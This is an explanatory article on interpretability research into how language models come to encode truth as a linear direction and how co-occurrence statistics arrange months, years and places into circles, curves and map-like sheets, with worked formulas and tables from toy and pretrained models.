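In ordinary text, true statements tend to come from certain authors, in certain styles and on certain topics, and they are usually more common than false ones. A researcher probing a finished model can't separate truth from these cues without thinking of a test for each one. A researcher who writes the training text can instead decide which cues go with truth, train a small model from scratch and check whether a truth direction still forms. For words such as "March" or "Ohio", a researcher can also count how often each pair of words occurs together in real text and calculate the directions that the counts imply.

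### Truth as a kind of author

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn about truth by learning about authors. Reliable sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they share, so a model can predict a text better if it represents which group the text comes from. The researchers use "persona" to mean what such a group has in common.

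One test used artificial arithmetic. Each line of training text named an author and gave an equation with an invented operator. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, one of which was randomly chosen as true. In one version of the data, two of the four authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so no author was reliable overall.

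Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on each version, then trained linear probes to predict whether its next answer would be true. They fitted the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the rest. The probes did better when the data contained reliable authors, and scored erratically when it didn't. Since the true meaning of each operator was chosen at random, the direction can't reflect correct arithmetic, and instead tracks which group an author belongs to.

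The evidence from a real model is weaker. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, while training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help. But the right answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", so Alpaca may have learned to say "no" more often instead of learning a truthful persona. On a separate set of misconceptions, its truthfulness rose from 54% to 59%, a gain within the margin of error.

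### Truth without authors or style

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained on generated examples instead of text written by people. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which are a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute (France, Paris; Churchill, British). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are drawn at random. Apart from the facts themselves, the only regularity is that the two statements in an example tend to be true or false together.

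A model can use the first pair to judge how far to trust its memory for the second. With very many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction loss is

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.056 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99 most of the saving comes from the rare false examples. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores the first pair gives each wrong attribute a probability of about 0.01/512, a loss of 10.8. A model that has recognised the example as false gives each attribute 1/512, a loss of 6.2.

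A transformer with one attention layer, trained with ρ = 0.99, memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but at that point it still predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, when this separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute after false pairs. Making false examples rarer delayed this change, which still occurred at ρ = 0.999 but never at ρ = 1.

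#### How the direction forms

The attention layer adds the memorised attribute to the hidden state when the model reads x, and subtracts the attribute given in the text when it reads y. The two cancel if the pair is true, but both remain if it is false, which makes the hidden state longer. This alone doesn't produce a truth direction, because the remaining attributes differ from one false pair to the next.

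| Pair | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| False: memory has A, text has B | (1, 1, −1) | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| False: memory has B, text has A | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

Before normalisation, the true state lies exactly halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, rescales each state to a fixed length, after which a cut-off on the first number separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model. Probes on the trained model also worked only after normalisation.

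The direction therefore tracks agreement between a stated attribute and a memorised one. In these data, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with the subject, and no statement contains "not". Truth, text probability and association coincide, so the experiment can't show which of them a direction in a large model follows. On negated statements, the direction found in this experiment would behave like the association signal in Llama's early layers.

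The toy data also make every falsehood random. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems and measured the share of probability they gave to the correct one. Matching the frequencies in the data would give 50%. The share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters when the errors were random, but 43.5% to 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. These figures describe the models' answers, not their hidden states, but they suggest that an account built on random errors may not extend to popular myths, which are consistent.

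### Checks on real text and pretrained models

To see whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.044% if false events were scattered at random. However, these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate article that denies several rumours would produce the same clustering. The test therefore measures denials more than false statements.

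In Llama-3-8B, the correct last word of a factual sentence was between a fifth and a quarter as likely after two false sentences as after true ones. Steering along the difference-in-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows how Llama acquired the direction.

Pythia-6.9B's developers published intermediate versions from its training, which allow a more direct comparison. The probe in this table was used to classify whether the preceding statements were true.

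| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memorisation and the truth signal rose together, without the long gap seen in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training kept introducing new facts. They found no sign that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but it may well arise differently in large models.

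### Twelve months from a table of counts

For months, years and places, the training text can be real. Karkada and colleagues counted which words occur within 16 words of each other in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They then built a table M, whose entries are close to the pointwise mutual information behind word analogies:

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability of the word pair, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words. Earlier work had shown that methods such as word2vec approximately learn the main eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that M multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

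Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. In a made-up table, let it be 64 for a month with itself, 32 for neighbours, and so on, halving with each further month down to 1 for months half a year apart. January's row is then

64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32

and every other row is the same list, shifted. Multiply January's row by a wave that runs once through the year (1, 0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and so on), and the sum is 127, or 127 times January's own value in the wave. For April, where the wave is 0, the sum is 0. Because the rows are shifted copies, the multiplier is 127 for every month, so the wave is an eigenvector. The general rule, with C(d) as the entry for a gap of d months, is

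λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), summed over d from 0 to 11

for a wave with k cycles a year. Each k from 1 to 5 gives a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue, and together they place the months on a circle of radius √(λ_k/6).

| Cycles a year | Eigenvalue | Radius | Angle between neighbouring months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 4.6 | 30° |
| 2 | 63 | 3.2 | 60° |
| 3 | 39 | 2.5 | 90° |

The two largest components form the calendar circle, and adding the third bends it into a saddle. The calculation's only information about the order of the seasons comes from the gaps in the table.

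Real counts come close to this pattern. In a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reports that the gap alone accounts for 87% of the variation in the month table. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second.

Years don't wrap around, so by the same reasoning their vectors form an open curve instead of a circle. In the Wikipedia vectors, that curve has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. For places, the waves run across a map and the vectors form a bent sheet. Karkada and colleagues built a table for 48 US states whose entries depend only on the distance between states, and its slowest waves resembled the main components of real word vectors.

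### Why a linear probe works on a curve

How well a linear probe does on these curves depends on how many waves it can add together. For a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1 around a closed loop,

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

A probe recovers 61% of the variance in x from the first wave alone, 76% from two waves and 94% from ten. Karkada and colleagues proved that the unexplained share falls at least as fast as 1/r for a loop, such as the calendar, and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components. Halving the unexplained share can therefore take twice as many components for a loop and four times as many for a map.

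### Removing the months' joint appearances

The months still form a circle without the sentences that mention two of them, because other words also vary with the season. Karkada and colleagues tested this by resetting every month–month entry in the Wikipedia co-occurrence table to its chance value and recomputing vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

Among the seasonal words, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalue of a seasonal wave grows with the number of seasonal words, while changing the 144 month–month entries in the co-occurrence table can shift it only by a limited amount. The circle therefore reflects seasonal patterns across the vocabulary, of which the calendar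 words are only a small part. This result depends on compression, because in theory vectors as long as the vocabulary would reproduce the whole table, including the altered entries.

### What carries over to transformers

The proofs cover word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found similar circles, curves and map waves in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Tokenization also affected these hidden states. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar hidden states. The largest component for US states separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. "May" was off the circle of months when it appeared alone, but moved towards it through the layers when it followed "The month of the year is".

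Other work gives reasons to expect the carry-over. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports finding the months arranged in order around a circle in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had read so far. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention patterns averaged over a whole corpus correlate strongly with co-occurrence, which would let co-occurrence counts shape deeper layers.

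The theory assumes that co-occurrence depends only on separation, an assumption that is least secure for places. The test covered states within one country, but *World Properties without World Models* reports that across the world, the information shared by static vectors and language models is mostly country membership. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones. The predicted waves still match, though their absolute sizes often don't.

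### Maps learned from tasks

Models may also learn maps from sources other than co-occurrence. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on answers to geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The text identified the cities only by codes such as c_0865 and never gave their coordinates. Linear probes recovered the coordinates from most of the models, but the models' internal representations had different shapes. Questions about distance produced thread-like shapes, questions about angles produced a sheet, and questions about compass directions produced scattered clusters. Probes can therefore recover similar maps from quite different internal arrangements.

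Park then took a model that had learned all seven kinds of question and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When this extra training included distance questions, a probe fitted to the original cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as after training on other questions. When the invented cities were in the data from the start, the probe located them as well as any others. So a direction that gives accurate locations for the original places may give wrong ones for places the model learned later.

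*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a model trained on random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Difference-in-means directions identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Editing the encoded position could make the model finish the route as if it were at the new position. But the directions were arranged mainly by which turns are legal, and less by closeness on the map. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. The model's task was to predict the next turn, and a direction that identifies an intersection also carries information about the turns available there.
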